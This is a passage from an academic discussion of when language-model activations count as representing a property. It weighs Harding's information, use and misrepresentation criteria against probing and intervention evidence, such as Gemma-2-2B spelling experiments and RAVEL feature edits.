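### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property of its input, such as whether a noun is plural:

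- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

Following Harding, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that researchers can test for information with probes. For example, a network trained to predict Othello moves receives only lists of moves, but probes can recover the positions of the pieces from its activations.

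The information criterion is easy to meet. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, the activations a model such as BERT produces for a sentence contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence itself. This follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem that earlier ruled out mutual information as a way to select distant causes. If carrying information about a property were enough to represent it, a printed sentence would represent its own grammar as well as BERT does.

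The use criterion is therefore the most important one for selecting content. It resembles Shea's requirement that a correlation explain success, but Harding applies it to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general theory should avoid this relativity to tasks, though it accepts that this does little harm in Harding's applications. The relativity may even be an advantage here. The same item might help a model with spelling in one prompt and with meaning in another, and with a general theory, we would have to decide whether it has one content or two.

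The need for a misrepresentation criterion is more controversial. Harding includes it because misrepresentation should explain a system's failures, just as correct representation explains its successes. *Representation in large language models* leaves it out, on the grounds that neither correct representation nor misrepresentation can explain anything without further facts about the system. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its own account of belief.

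The case of "short" shows why misrepresentation is still worth considering. If the "starts with S" item represents that a word starts with S when it is active, and that the word does not when it is inactive, then its inactivity on "short" is a misrepresentation, and we would expect the model to misspell the word. But the model gives the right first letter. The better explanation is that the dictionary has divided one representation between two items, so the error is in our choice of vehicle rather than in the network.

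### What interventions show

To test whether a network uses information in its activations, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on its output. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word. They set each active dictionary item to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct letter over the others. For "short", switching off the item specific to that word had by far the largest effect.

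This item is active only for forms of "short", so its activity makes many conditions nearly certain, including that the word starts with S, ends with T, has five letters and can describe a person's height. We cannot determine from probabilities alone which of these the model uses to answer. The researchers therefore removed only the part of the item's direction that lay along the probe for "starts with S", and repeated the experiment. Switching off what remained no longer had a significant effect, so the model was using the item's information about the first letter, not its other information about the word.

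This is strong evidence about content, and it also bears on the choice of vehicle. The item's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the figure for the main "starts with S" item. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main item was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. The probe's direction is a better vehicle for spelling than either item because it explains the model's answers for both "short" and other words starting with S, which neither item does alone. However, researchers have to decide which condition to look for before they can train a probe, and dictionaries were attractive partly because they seemed to make this unnecessary.

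Another test, RAVEL, checks whether a model's facts about the same thing can be changed separately. A mention of Paris raises the probability that a text concerns France and that people there speak French. Researchers replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still describes its people as speaking French. Success shows that the model can use information about the country separately from information about the language, although the two nearly always occur together in ordinary text.

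The test is less informative about individual items because it trains a *mask* to select which items to replace, so a successful edit may depend on a large combination of them. Korznikov and colleagues found that ordinary dictionaries scored about 0.72–0.74 on this test when at least 160 items were active per token. Dictionaries whose directions had to stay near random starting points did as well or better, reaching 0.78. Frozen random directions scored 0.57–0.62. The edits therefore show that the model uses the information, but not that it divides the information as the dictionary does.

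Gerasimov and colleagues switched off stable items and showed that these items mattered for prediction. Their experiment could not show what the items represented, because switching off an item removes everything it contributes at once. To select a content, an intervention has to change the information about one condition while preserving the information about rival conditions, as the experiment on "short" did.

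A small or absent effect is also hard to interpret. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that later layers seem to correct small disturbances, so a network might use information that a weak intervention fails to disrupt. In the spelling experiments, interventions on the word had little effect after layer 17, because the model had already copied information about the word's first letter to a later position in the prompt.

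Some rival interpretations remain even after a well-designed intervention. In the spelling task, the word starts with S exactly when the correct answer is S, so the component along the probe could represent either. A prompt that asked for the last letter would help separate them. If the component were just as strong on "short" when the correct answer was T, it would not represent "the answer is S". But no prompt could separate "the word starts with S" from "the word comes under S in an alphabetical list", because the same words satisfy both conditions.
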